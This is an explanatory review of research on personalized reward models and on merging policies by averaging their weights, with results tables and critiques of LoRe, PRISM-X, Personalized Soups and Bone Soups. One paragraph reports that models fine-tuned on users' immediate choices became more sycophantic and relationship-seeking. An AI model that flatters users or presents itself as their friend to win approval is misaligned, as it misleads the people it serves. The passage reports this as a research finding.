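PersonalLLM contains 10,402 prompts with responses from eight language models, and ten reward models score every response. Each simulated user has ten weights, one for each reward model, and prefers the response with the higher weighted sum of scores. These users suit a low-rank reward model perfectly, because their true rewards are mixtures of the same ten functions and they never make mistakes.

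The other datasets in the table record real choices. TL;DR annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts and rated up to four responses to each. Researchers turn these ratings into pairwise comparisons. Chatbot Arena users compared chatbots' answers to questions on any subject.

| Dataset | Method tested | Who chose | Seen and unseen users | Comparisons per seen and unseen user |
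|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM | LoRe | Simulated users | 1,000 and 1,000 | 45 and 9 |
| TL;DR | LoRe | Annotators | 20 and 20 | 100 or 150, and 50 |
| PRISM | LoRe | Participants from 75 countries | 643 and 643 | About 4 each |
| Community Alignment | Reward Basis Decomposition | Participants from five countries | 140 and 60 | Median of 225 in all, with 5 to 50 used to fit unseen users |
| Chatbot Arena | PerSPL | Frequent users | 19 and 19 | 25 and 12 |

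PRISM makes differences in taste hard to detect. It instructed its models to keep answers under 50 words, so a preference for long or short answers could hardly appear. Participants also judged answers to their own prompts, so the data don't directly measure how often two people would disagree about the same pair of answers.

### LoRe's reported gains

Bose and colleagues compared LoRe with a pooled model, which fits one linear layer to all users' comparisons, and with two earlier personalized methods. VPL (variational preference learning) encodes a user's comparisons as a vector, and PAL describes each user as a mixture of prototype users. All four used embeddings from the same existing reward model. The table shows held-out pairwise accuracy for unseen users, in percent.

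| Method | PersonalLLM, most varied users | TL;DR, 100 per seen user | TL;DR, 150 per seen user | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 76.1 | 57.3 | 57.3 | 57.3 |
| Pooled model | 86.4 | 60.0 | 64.3 | 61.0 |
| VPL | 86.5 | 62.1 | 62.7 | 58.2 |
| PAL | 86.5 | 64.9 | 63.8 | 59.0 |
| LoRe | 93.3 | 66.2 | 66.7 | 71.0 |

On TL;DR, LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 points to 2.4 when each seen user supplied 150 comparisons instead of 100. The extra data improved the pooled model by 4.3 points and LoRe by 0.5. Each annotator had about 2,000 comparisons available for training, far more than either test used, so LoRe's advantage may come partly from how little data the pooled model had.

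The ten-point gain on PRISM is surprising because four choices between short answers seem unlikely to reveal that much about a person. The gain is larger than on PersonalLLM, where the users fit LoRe's assumptions exactly and supplied twice as many comparisons, each between their highest- and lowest-scored responses. LoRe was also 71.0 percent accurate for both seen and unseen PRISM users, while the pooled model was three points less accurate for unseen users than for seen ones.

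### The formatting error

Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stores each chosen response as plain text and each rejected response as a Python list, so the rejected responses reach the reward model wrapped in brackets and quotation marks. A model can pick the right response by its punctuation without learning anyone's preferences, and this also works on the test data, which has the same flaw. Accuracy was about 98 percent, but fell to about 59 percent when both responses had the same format, no better than the existing reward model. The drop is almost certainly for PRISM, because the existing model scores 59.0 percent there and 64.0 percent on Community Alignment.

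The code's second mistake was in an optional penalty that keeps LoRe's basis close to the existing reward model's output layer. The code read a column from an internal matrix instead of that layer. The researchers corrected both mistakes before running their own comparison.

The formatting error explains the 98 percent but not LoRe's published 71.0 percent. The published pooled model was a linear layer on the same embeddings, so it should have learned to recognize the brackets too, yet it scored only 62.5 percent across all PRISM users. The existing reward model's published score was 58.0 percent, close to the 59.0 percent that Eldagla and colleagues measured with the correct output layer. The 62.5 and 58.0 percent scores suggest that the published results didn't come from the released code as it stands.

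Eldagla and colleagues report that private correspondence with LoRe's authors indicates the preprocessing bug affected the published accuracies. Readers can check the code but not that correspondence. Until someone reproduces the 71.0 percent with correctly formatted data, it shouldn't count as evidence that a few comparisons are enough to personalize a reward.

Later papers that include LoRe don't necessarily have this problem. Xu and colleagues ran LoRe's released implementation on the same embeddings as their pooled model, which scored between 63 and 65 percent on TL;DR. If every rejected response had carried a recognizable mark, the pooled model should have scored almost perfectly, so their data probably doesn't contain the error. The same check works for any paper that reuses LoRe's code.

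### Removing the personal part of the reward

Reward Basis Decomposition, the method that Eldagla and colleagues propose, splits each user's weights into two parts:

r_u(x, y) = e(x, y) · V(w̄ + δ_u).

Here e(x, y) is the frozen embedding, the columns of V are the basis functions, w̄ is the same for everyone, and δ_u is user u's deviation from w̄. Training fits V, w̄ and the δ_u together, with separate penalties on the size of the common reward V·w̄ and the personal deviations V·δ_u. Setting every δ_u to zero after training leaves only the common reward, and the change in accuracy measures how much the personal terms contribute.

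On Community Alignment, the full model correctly predicted 67.0 percent of held-out choices, three percentage points more than the existing reward model. The personal terms changed accuracy by −0.07 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.19 across settings and runs, so the whole improvement came from the population direction.

The researchers then looked for conditions where the personal terms might help. They tried penalties from 0 to 16 on the deviations and found no gain at any value. They also found no gain among the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons or the 37 with at least 250. A user's own fitted direction predicted their choices about as well as another user's did, on both this dataset and PRISM.

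The result without any penalty is odd. Unpenalized personal terms usually overfit and reduce accuracy, but here they had almost no effect. Training stops when the validation score levels off, which may have happened before the personal terms had grown much. If so, the sweep over penalties is less informative than it looks.

In a separate test, the researchers fitted V and w̄ to 140 users, froze them, and learned only δ_u for 60 new users. The table shows accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over three runs.

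| Comparisons per new user | Existing reward model | Population direction | With personal terms | Effect of personal terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.4 | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 65.5 | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.3 | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 63.8 | 66.6 | 66.1 | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

The population direction worked as well for new users as for those in the training data, and fitting δ_u never improved on it. This isn't independent evidence that people lack distinctive tastes. If the personal terms did nothing for users in the training data, V may lack the directions on which people differ, and fitting weights for a new user can't add them.

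The method does find personal preferences when they are strong and simple. In a test with 60 simulated users who judged the same pool of responses, at least two users made opposite choices on 37 percent of the pairs. A single common direction predicted 52 percent of the held-out choices, while users' own directions predicted 91 percent. In another test, with a disagreement planted in PRISM, the common direction reached 57 percent and users' own directions reached 88 percent.

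The accuracy of a shared direction depends heavily on how it is trained. On PRISM, the best direction from ordinary logistic regression predicted 57.6 percent of choices, while the population direction predicted 63.3 percent. Both are single linear functions of the same embeddings, and neither uses information about the individual, so the 5.7-point difference must come from training. That gap is about as large as LoRe's biggest gain on TL;DR. If a personalized method beats a poorly tuned pooled model by a few points, the whole gain may therefore come from better training.

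Adapting to each person didn't improve predictions the way adapting to the dataset did. The shared direction transfers well between people in the same dataset but poorly between datasets. When the researchers split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves, the direction from one half predicted 67.0 percent of the other half's choices, and that half's own direction predicted 67.2 percent. The PRISM direction predicted only 59.8 percent of choices on Community Alignment, fewer than the existing reward model did.

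These results come from a preprint that tested one reward model's frozen embeddings on two real datasets. Those embeddings may lack features on which people differ, and no head can recover missing features. Averages can also hide benefits for a few people. If one user in fifty gained 10 points and nobody else changed, average accuracy would rise by 0.2 points, about the same as the variation between runs. The findings are good evidence against a general benefit from this kind of head on these datasets, but they don't show that people have no individual preferences.

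### Gains on TL;DR and Chatbot Arena

Xu and colleagues provide the best evidence that low-rank heads might help real people. They tested on TL;DR and Chatbot Arena, giving every method the same data splits and labeled comparisons. Their own method, PerSPL, also learns from unlabeled responses. The table shows percent accuracy for seen and unseen users. On TL;DR, each seen user supplied 100 comparisons.

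| Method | TL;DR, seen | TL;DR, unseen | Chatbot Arena, seen | Chatbot Arena, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 64.5 | 64.6 | 80.3 | 76.9 |
| Pooled model | 63.2 | 64.3 | 80.3 | 78.1 |
| LoRe | 65.3 | 68.4 | 81.3 | 78.4 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 70.0 | 69.8 | 80.7 | 77.2 |
| PerSPL | 70.7 | 70.1 | 83.0 | 81.0 |

LoRe beat the pooled model by 2.1 and 4.1 points on TL;DR, but by only 0.8 and 2.5 points with 150 comparisons per seen user. Part of the TL;DR gain reported in the LoRe paper therefore reappears on independently prepared data, and it again shrinks as the training data grows.

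But the pooled model is a weak baseline here. It did no better than the existing reward model it started from, and its accuracy varied by about four points between runs. Training settings also had a large effect. PerSPL uses the same kind of head as LoRe. Trained only on the labeled comparisons, without its additional techniques, it reached 69.5 percent for seen users, 4.2 points above LoRe. That gap is twice LoRe's lead over the pooled model.

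Meta Reward Modeling's lead may not come from personalization either, because its adaptation step is so small that much of the advantage could come from the starting point all users share. The main comparison has no baseline that uses the same weights for every user, so it can't show how much of any method's lead comes from fitting each individual.

The Chatbot Arena test has only 571 comparisons from 38 people, about 15 each, so LoRe's 0.3-point lead for unseen users amounts to roughly one comparison. PerSPL's lead is larger, but it also learned from more than 3,000 additional responses, and the test doesn't separate the effect of that data from that of personal weights.

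### How much room there is to personalize

Personalization can help only where a shared model makes mistakes that knowing a person's own preferences would correct. Dong and colleagues define this room for improvement as the gap between the shared model's accuracy and how consistently people make the same choices, because no model can perfectly predict someone who would choose differently the next time. They suggest that people are probably at most 90 percent consistent.

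One measure of how far individuals depart from the group is how often each user agrees with the majority. On TL;DR, five annotators agreed with the majority on 81 to 87 percent of pairs. Simulated users did so on 33 to 93 percent of pairs in PersonalLLM and 51 to 59 percent in P-SOUPS, a dataset that pairs opposite styles of answer.

The gains followed the same pattern. On TL;DR, all the methods performed about equally well, except one that looked up similar past choices and put them in the prompt. On P-SOUPS, where users disagree about almost everything, the gap between methods reached 36 percent. The study didn't test a low-rank head, so it can't show how well one works, but its results explain why success on simulated users is a poor guide to success on TL;DR.

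The agreement figures suggest that improving the shared reward should come first. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right for each of these five annotators more than 80 percent of the time, whereas the best method in Xu and colleagues' test reached 71 percent. The two studies used different sets of annotators, and each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority, which raises the agreement. Even so, existing models apparently still fail to capture much of what annotators have in common.

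An average can hide a user whose preferences the shared model predicts badly. One simulated PersonalLLM user agreed with the majority on only 33 percent of pairs. The pooled model failed to predict this user's preferences, a separate reward model trained on the user's own data succeeded, and a model with both shared parameters and a learned user vector succeeded only partly. Sharing parameters can therefore pull predictions for an unusual user toward the majority's preferences, even when the model also has personal parameters.

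Training a reward model on one person's preferences can also damage its other abilities. Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a reward model separately for individual users. Its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20 percent when the users were simulated, but hardly changed when they came from TL;DR. Training only a new head on a frozen backbone leaves the rest of the network unchanged, so it may do less damage, but the new head could still rank unsafe answers higher.

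### A benchmark of unstated needs

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can recognize what a particular person wants from an answer. It uses 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society from an existing dataset that lists what each asker wanted the answer to cover. For each question, the language model Gemini 3 Flash wrote one response that covered these points and another that avoided them. Human raters gave the responses that covered the points about 4.9 out of 5 for meeting the asker's needs, and the others about 1.5.

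The table shows accuracy in percent for some of the reward models.

| Model | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 59.3 | 57.5 | 60.9 |
| VPL | 58.3 | 67.3 | 67.0 |
| PAL | 48.8 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| InternLM2-7B, a general reward model | 66.0 | 71.7 | 75.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash as the judge | 72.4 | 75.9 | 75.5 |

VPL beat the pooled model by 10 points on lifestyle questions and 6 on society questions. These gains may have nothing to do with personalization, because Ma and colleagues by default did not give the reward models the askers' past questions. The personalized methods were also trained on other people's choices from Chatbot Arena, and the benchmark has only one question per user. Two general models given no information about the askers did better than any of the personalized methods.

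General models can do well because the two responses also differ in overall quality. Raters scored the preferred responses at about 4.9 for helpfulness and the others at 4.3 to 4.6. An answer that covers the points the asker cares about is often better for anyone.

No two users in the benchmark judge the same pair, so it doesn't test whether a model can represent disagreement. A low-rank head could handle opposite tastes well and still fail on this benchmark because it can't infer an unstated need from past questions. The comparison didn't include LoRe, so it doesn't show whether such a head would succeed.

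Higher accuracy on test pairs doesn't guarantee better answers either. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to pick the best of 16 generated answers, and also to train policies. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and answer quality was 0.26 for picking and 0.37 for training. With only six models, these correlations could easily have arisen by chance.

### What people preferred in conversation

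The most direct evidence about whether people notice personalization comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*. Two years after the original PRISM study, 530 of its participants, from 52 countries, returned to talk to four models without knowing which was which:

- a general model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters;
- the same model after training on everyone's PRISM choices together;
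- a personalized version that also learned an embedding for each participant;
- a Llama model whose prompt described the participant's demographics, in some cases with a summary of their preferences.

The personalized version places ten learned vectors before the user's prompt. As in LoRe, each user has their own weights for mixing components that all users share. But the mixture goes into the policy's input, whereas LoRe's weights combine the outputs of a reward model. The experiment can therefore show whether individual choices contain useful information, but not whether a reward head would extract it.

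Participants first saw one answer from each model to the same prompt and picked a favorite. After longer conversations, they rated the models from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for a weekly subscription.

| Model | Favorite first answer, % | Rating compared with the general model | Weekly payment compared with the general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model | 22.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trained on pooled choices | 28.5 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
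| Personalized version | 31.8 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on pooled choices accounted for three-quarters of the personalized version's improvement in ratings. The remaining difference, 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, was statistically significant. The difference in first choices was borderline, equivalent to a 53–47 split if people had chosen between only these two models. Participants' rankings of the two models after the full conversations did not differ significantly.

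Even this small gain may not come from personalization, because the personalized version also has more parameters and a different training objective, which could have improved its answers for everyone. Giving some participants another person's embedding would have checked this, but none of the four models was tested this way.

The pooled model may already adapt to people through their prompts. One person may ask about religion and another for help with code, and the model can learn different preferences for each kind of prompt. Kirk and colleagues suggest this as one reason for the small gap. Outdated preferences are a less likely reason, since 92 percent of participants agreed that what they had written two years earlier still described what they wanted.

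The poor result for prompting probably doesn't apply to today's best systems. The prompted models were small, and their answers were shorter than the others. Across the experiment, each additional 100 characters in a first answer multiplied its odds of being chosen by about 1.6. After adjusting for length, prompting no longer had a significant disadvantage in first choices or rankings. The personalized version kept an advantage over the general model, so longer answers don't fully explain its success.

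Training on people's choices also amplified traits that may not be good for them. GPT-5.4 scored the answers for each trait from 1 to 10. The two fine-tuned models scored 0.50 points higher than the others for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement, and 0.63 higher for relationship-seeking, such as presenting themselves as a friend. They were also 0.46 points more specific and slightly less willing to take a clear position. At equal length, participants rewarded specificity most, but they also rated more sycophantic and relationship-seeking answers higher.

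These comparisons show a risk of sycophancy for any reward trained on immediate choices. A user head that predicts those choices more accurately could increase flattery for the people who respond to it most. But the comparisons group the pooled and personalized models together, so they don't show that personal parameters make a model more sycophantic.

Kirk and colleagues also measured how consistent people are. They ranked the four models by each participant's ratings and compared that ranking with the one the participant gave directly. The two rankings had the same favorite 68.8 percent of the time, and their rank correlation was 0.57. If there were no ties, people ordered about 79 percent of pairs the same way both times. A reward model that predicts 63 percent of choices may therefore be closer to the practical limit than it seems, although the PRISM test pairs were different.

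### How simulated users differed

Kirk and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing each participant, using that person's demographics, values and stated preferences. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their choices ranked the four models in the same overall order as the real participants' choices. When they judged the participants' transcripts instead, the pooled and personalized models swapped places. Simulation therefore detected the large differences between models but was unreliable on the small difference between these two, which matters most for personalization.

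The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. Given a participant's own transcripts, they picked that person's favorite 40 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. After holding their own conversations, they picked it only 32 percent of the time. A method that appears to suit a simulated user may therefore not suit the real person.

Presentation order explains some of the errors. In their own conversations, the simulated users ranked the first model best in 45 percent of trials and the last model best in 7 percent, although the order was random. People ranked the first model best 24 percent of the time and the last model best 29 percent of the time.

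The simulated users were also more agreeable than the people they represented, revealed more about themselves and often repeated details from their profiles, while the people wrote short, informal messages. The simulated users tended to discuss general policy debates such as universal basic income, whereas some topics, including abortion and recent news, came up only in the human conversations. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real people, especially when discussing emotional wellbeing.

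## How can separately trained policies be combined by averaging their weights?

A user head scores responses but doesn't write them, and a private adapter needs a training run for each user. Model merging avoids both problems by averaging the parameters of policies trained in advance, one for each reward. (Engineers also call these parameters "weights", which are unrelated to the user weights of a reward.) Two papers from 2023 established the method for language models. Both used LLaMA-7B, which is far weaker than current models, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. Later papers still build on their method and compare new ones with it.

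### The recipe

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, proceed in three stages:

1. **Training.** They copy one pre-trained model N times and train each copy by reinforcement learning on a different reward, keeping all other settings the same. This gives N sets of parameters, θ₁ to θ_N.
2. **Selection.** They form averages λ₁θ₁ + … + λ_Nθ_N for many sets of non-negative merge coefficients. Each merged policy answers some validation prompts, and the one that scores highest on the user's own reward wins.
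3. **Use.** The winning policy answers the user's prompts. It is the same size as each policy that went into it, so it costs no more to run.

If the user's weights on the rewards are known, developers can use them as merge coefficients instead of searching for the best ones. In image captioning tests, this worked nearly as well as the best coefficients found.

The name "rewarded soup" comes from "model soups", an earlier method that averages networks trained for the same objective with different settings to produce a single, more reliable network. A rewarded soup instead offers a range of compromises between objectives.

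In the LLaMA tests, each policy consisted of a low-rank adapter on a common frozen model. Leaving out the fixed scale, averaging the matrices W + B_k·A_k gives W + Σ λ_k·B_k·A_k, so developers only have to store the adapters. Averaging the two thin factors separately gives a different network. With two policies and equal coefficients, the update becomes

½(B₁ + B₂) · ½(A₁ + A₂) = ¼(B₁A₁ + B₂A₂ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁).

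This halves each policy's contribution compared with the true average and adds two products that neither training run produced.

### Why the policies need a common start

Averaging the parameters of two good networks can produce a useless one. For example, suppose a network with two neurons computes max(0, a·x) + max(0, b·x). It outputs the absolute value of x when a = 1 and b = −1, and also when the neurons swap roles, with a = −1 and b = 1. Averaging these two networks gives a = b = 0, so the output is always zero.

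Networks trained from different random starts often differ in this way, because nothing determines which neuron takes which role. Copies of one pre-trained model begin with every neuron in the same role, and fine-tuning usually moves the parameters only a short distance. When two policies are close, the merged network's output is approximately the average of their outputs:

f(x; λ₁θ₁ + λ₂θ₂) ≈ λ₁·f(x; θ₁) + λ₂·f(x; θ₂).

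The error is roughly proportional to the square of the distance between θ₁ and θ₂. Running both networks and averaging their outputs avoids this error and worked better for captioning, but it doubles the computation for every answer.

Merging still worked well when Rame and colleagues doubled the number of training steps for news summaries and image captions. They tested this because longer training could push the policies too far apart to merge.

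### Connectivity and Pareto-optimality

The method relies on two working hypotheses. The first is linear mode connectivity. If R_k(θ) is the average score on reward k of the policy with parameters θ, then for every reward and every choice of coefficients,

R_k(Σ λ_i·θ_i) ≥ Σ λ_i·R_k(θ_i).

In words, the merged policy scores at least as well on each reward as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. Earlier work used the term for a single measure, such as accuracy, but here the inequality must hold for all N rewards at once.

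The other hypothesis is that the merged policies cover the whole Pareto front, meaning that for every Pareto-optimal policy, some set of coefficients gives a merged policy with the same rewards. "Optimal" here is relative to the policies that the same fine-tuning procedure can reach.

Suppose a policy trained for concision scores 0.9 on concision and 0.3 on detail, and a policy trained for detail scores 0.3 and 0.9. Connectivity requires that averaging their weights equally produce a policy that scores at least 0.6 on both. A merged policy that scores 0.65 on both meets this requirement. But if scalarized training on the sum of the two rewards produces a policy that scores 0.75 on both, the merged policy isn't Pareto-optimal, and a user who wants an equal balance would be better off with the trained one.

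Pareto-optimality therefore matters most to users. If it holds, some merged policy is the best available for anyone whose reward is a weighted sum of the N rewards, although its merging coefficients may differ from that person's reward weights. Rame and colleagues prove approximate versions of both hypotheses only for simplified rewards and otherwise rely on experiments.

Testing connectivity only requires scoring the policies. Pareto-optimality is harder to test because nobody knows the best achievable front, so the researchers compare merged policies with policies from scalarized training. But with two measures of image quality, the merged policies beat the scalarized ones, so the scalarized ones can't have been optimal. A merged policy that only matches scalarized training may therefore also fall short of the best possible policy.

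### How many training runs merging saves

With N rewards and reward weights that vary in steps of 1/m, scalarized training takes (m + N − 1 choose N − 1) runs, one for each combination of weights, while merging takes only N, one for each reward.

| Rewards | Runs for merging | Scalarized runs, steps of 0.1 | Scalarized runs, steps of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 3 | 66 | 231 |
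| 4 | 4 | 286 | 1,771 |
| 5 | 5 | 1,001 | 10,626 |

Adding a reward to an existing collection takes one new training run and leaves the old policies unchanged, whereas scalarized training has to cover all the new combinations of rewards.

These counts exaggerate the saving if users would accept a policy trained for reward weights close to their own. Rame and colleagues therefore also compared the average reward of users whose preferences were spread evenly between two rewards. Each user got the best available policy, either from mergers of two trained policies or from M policies that were each trained on a fixed weighted sum of the rewards. Training on weighted sums took far more than two runs to match the average reward from merging.

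However, the M sets of weights were drawn at random from eleven, so a closely spaced pair such as 0.1 and 0.2 counted as much as a well-spaced one. A developer who spaced the runs sensibly would need fewer, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to scalarized training. Merging still has a clear advantage with four or five rewards, where even a coarse grid takes dozens of runs.

### Tests with LLaMA-7B

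Rame and colleagues started from an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B model and trained each policy with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. They used publicly available reward models.

| Task | Rewards |
|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries of Reuters news | Completeness, and faithfulness to the article |
| One-sentence summaries of Reddit posts | The same two |
| Answers to technical questions from Stack Exchange | Two models of general answer quality |
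| Movie reviews | The same two as for Stack Exchange |
| Conversation with an assistant | Two, then four, models of general answer quality |

In the two-reward tests, the merged policies scored above the straight line between the scores of the two original policies, as connectivity requires. The curve of their scores also passed through the point reached by a policy trained on the average of both rewards.

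The researchers trained scalarized policies for a range of weights only on the two summary tasks. They compared the methods by the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for scalarized training, about 7 percent smaller. On Reddit summaries, merging had the smaller area by less than 1 percent, 1.176 against 1.186. The areas depend on the scale of the rewards, so they aren't comparable between tasks. Without repeated runs, it is unclear whether either difference exceeds chance. Merging with two training runs came close to a method that needed many more, but these two results don't show that merging produces the best possible compromises.

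Summaries of an article about vigilante mobs in Malawi killing people they suspected of being vampires show the trade-off. The summary from the policy trained for completeness mentioned the mobs, the suspected vampires and the no-go zones declared by the UN and the US embassy. With a weight of λ = 0.4 on the faithfulness policy, the merged policy's summary gave the number of deaths and kept the no-go zones. The summary from the policy trained for faithfulness was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death." It contains fewer claims that could be wrong but tells the reader much less. The merged policies' text stayed grammatical, and its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a language model finds the text, lay between those of the original policies.

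These tests are fairly easy for merging. Outside the summary tasks, all the reward models score whether an answer is adequate, so their scores conflict less than the ratings of people with opposite tastes would. In captioning, merging did better compared with scalarized training when the two rewards were more similar. Adding a third policy, trained on the average of both rewards, also improved the merged policies in captioning, so merging only the original two wasn't fully Pareto-optimal.

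### Personalized soups and declared preferences

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Personalized Soups*, applied merging to preferences that really do conflict between users. They defined three pairs:

- **Expertise:** an answer for an elementary school student, or one that only a PhD student in the field could understand.
- **Informativeness:** a concise answer, or one that leaves out no background.
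- **Style:** a friendly and funny answer, or an unfriendly one.

A simulated user states one preference from each of three pairs, which gives eight possible combinations. The system merges the policies trained for those three preferences, so it needs six policies to serve all eight kinds of user. That is only two fewer than training one policy per combination, but the difference grows quickly with more pairs. Ten pairs would need 20 policies instead of 1,024.

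The starting model was Tulu-7B, an instruction-tuned version of LLaMA-7B. For each preference, a larger Tulu model wrote two answers to each of 10,000 prompts, and GPT-4 picked the one that fitted the preference better. The reward models learned from these comparisons and from comparisons with a neutral and a negative answer, since training only on pairs of good answers had given less robust results. PPO then trained each policy on a different preference.

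The main alternative, prompted multi-objective training, puts a user's three preferences in the prompt and trains a single policy on all eight combinations, using the average of the three rewards. Jang and colleagues argue that this becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of preferences. Merging would save less if the prompted policy could handle combinations missing from its training data, which they didn't test.

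GPT-4 compared answers to 50 prompts for each of the eight combinations. Twenty-four crowdworkers together made 30 comparisons per combination for each pair of methods. The judges compared two answers on each of the three preferences, and the answer that won on more of them won overall. The table shows each method's average win rate against the other five, in percent, ignoring ties.

| Method | Judged by GPT-4 | Judged by people |
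|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44.0 | 42.4 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 43.6 | 46.7 |
| Preferences in the prompt, no further training | 51.7 | 44.7 |
| Imitating the answers that GPT-4 chose | 53.0 | 52.2 |
| Prompted multi-objective training | 52.5 | 58.7 |
| Merging | 55.2 | 55.3 |

GPT-4 ranked merging first, while people preferred prompted multi-objective training. The human result deserves more trust because GPT-4 also made the choices used for training, so the policies had learned to satisfy the same judge. But in direct comparisons, people preferred the prompted policy 86 times and merging 67 times, with 87 ties, while GPT-4 preferred merging 174 times and the prompted policy 154 times. Differences this small could easily have arisen by chance.

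The published averages from human evaluation also don't match the paper's detailed tallies. For example, the starting model won 58 comparisons against the imitation method and lost 118, a win rate of 33 percent, but the summary table gives 41 percent. Recomputing the averages from the tallies gives 57.5 percent for imitation, 57.2 percent for prompted multi-objective training and 54.2 percent for merging. Merging still beats ordinary RLHF and plain prompting, but it drops to third, behind two methods that train one policy on all the preferences.

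Jang and colleagues also chose each policy's training checkpoint by its average reward on the same 50 prompts they used for evaluation. This probably made the reinforcement learning methods look somewhat better than they would on new prompts.

The merged policies' example answers had flaws. When asked whether a banana is a fruit or a herb, the policy merged to be informative and unfriendly ended its answer by offering further help. Other answers contained invented words such as "herblmdal". The paper doesn't show the separate policies' answers to this question, so merging may not have caused these flaws.

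The test also leaves out the hardest kind of merger, averaging opposite policies such as a friendly one and an unfriendly one. The six preferences conflict between users, but no user chooses both sides of a pair. The experiment therefore shows that merging can combine different qualities in one answer, but not that it can produce a good compromise between opposites.

### Adding preferences and losing general helpfulness

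Merging should be most useful when new preferences appear after training. Jang and colleagues added two styles, sassy and sarcastic, which raised the number of combinations from 8 to 16. They trained two new policies for merging and kept the other six, but retrained the prompted policy on all 16 combinations. In GPT-4 evaluations, merging then won 59.06 percent of comparisons, excluding ties, up from 53.04 percent with eight combinations.

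This is good evidence that new policies can be added to a collection without retraining the old ones. The evidence that merging was better than retraining is weaker, because only GPT-4 judged this test. In the earlier test with eight combinations, people ranked these two methods in the opposite order from GPT-4.

Specializing in declared preferences also meant missing the improvement in general helpfulness that ordinary RLHF brought. When GPT-4 judged which answer was better in general, with no preferences mentioned, ordinary RLHF did best, and the merged policies were about as helpful as the starting model. The prompted and imitation policies did about as well as the merged ones. Simply putting preferences in the starting model's prompt made its answers clearly less helpful.

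Some of this loss is unavoidable. If a user asks for an unfriendly answer that only a PhD student could follow, most other people will find it less helpful. But an answer can also become less accurate or less relevant, which no user wants. The comparison doesn't separate these two kinds of loss.

### What later work has kept

Researchers still use the 2023 recipe as a baseline, often with a different training method. For example, *OrthAlign* (2025) trains the separate policies by direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. It then averages the policies' parameters in the same way, using the user's preference weights as coefficients, so merging doesn't depend on PPO.

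Low-rank adapters may make merging harder, although both 2023 papers used them. *OrthAlign* cites evidence that the changes learned by adapters match less well between models than the changes from full fine-tuning. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025) warns that if the separate policies differ too much, the merged policy can do badly on every reward.

Other methods also train several policies but don't average their parameters. *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2026) uses several diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step, each specialized in one reward. At every step, the method combines their probability distributions according to the user's weights. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) looks for a small set of policies that can serve many weightings. *LEMUR* (Adikari, Peng and colleagues,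 2026) trains a population of policies for simulated robots on different weightings of several teachers' learned rewards, and each user picks one policy. These approaches don't rely on connectivity, but they either run several models at once or limit users to the policies that exist.

### Bone Soups: training on mixed rewards

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bone Soups*, keep the parameter averaging and change what the original policies learn. Each policy trains on a mixture in which one reward dominates. With two rewards, the training objectives are

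h₁ = β·R₁ + (1 − β)·R₂ and h₂ = (1 − β)·R₁ + β·R₂,

where β is between 0.5 and 1. Setting β to 1 gives rewarded soups. In a toy problem with two quadratic rewards, the best compromise is at (2, −0.6). Averaging two single-reward solutions gives (2, 0), while averaging two mixed-reward solutions gives about (2, −0.58).

The merge coefficients must take the mixtures into account. Suppose β = 0.6 and a user gives R₁ a weight of 0.8. Using 0.8 and 0.2 as coefficients would correspond to a weight of only 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56 on R₁, so the user would get an almost even balance. Bone Soups instead chooses coefficients that recover the user's weights μ₁ and μ₂:

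λ₁ = (μ₁ + β − 1) / (2β − 1), with λ₂ = 1 − λ₁.

| User's weights on R₁ and R₂ | Coefficients in rewarded soups | Coefficients in Bone Soups, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.6 and 0.4 | 1 and 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 2 and −1 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 3 and −2 |

The last two rows show a drawback of this design. The coefficients still sum to one, but a negative coefficient puts the merged policy outside the line segment between the two trained policies. Linear mode connectivity applies only to points on that segment, so it gives no reason to expect good results outside it. The closer β is to 0.5, the further the method must extrapolate. At β = 0.51, the user with weights 0.8 and 0.2 would need coefficients of 15.5 and −14.5. Moderate extrapolation worked in the experiments, and the extrapolated policies beat policies trained on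 a single reward.

To choose β, Xie and colleagues try 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the normal training time each and keep the best value. This adds up to 0.6 training runs per policy, so the method needs more compute than rewarded soups but far less than a grid of scalarized runs.

The tests of this method used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an assistant task and on summarizing Reddit posts. The table shows hypervolume, which here measures the area that a method's policies cover, so higher is better.

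| Method | Helpful and harmless | Helpful and humorous | Faithful and preferred summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded soups | 1.06 | 1.12 | 0.61 |
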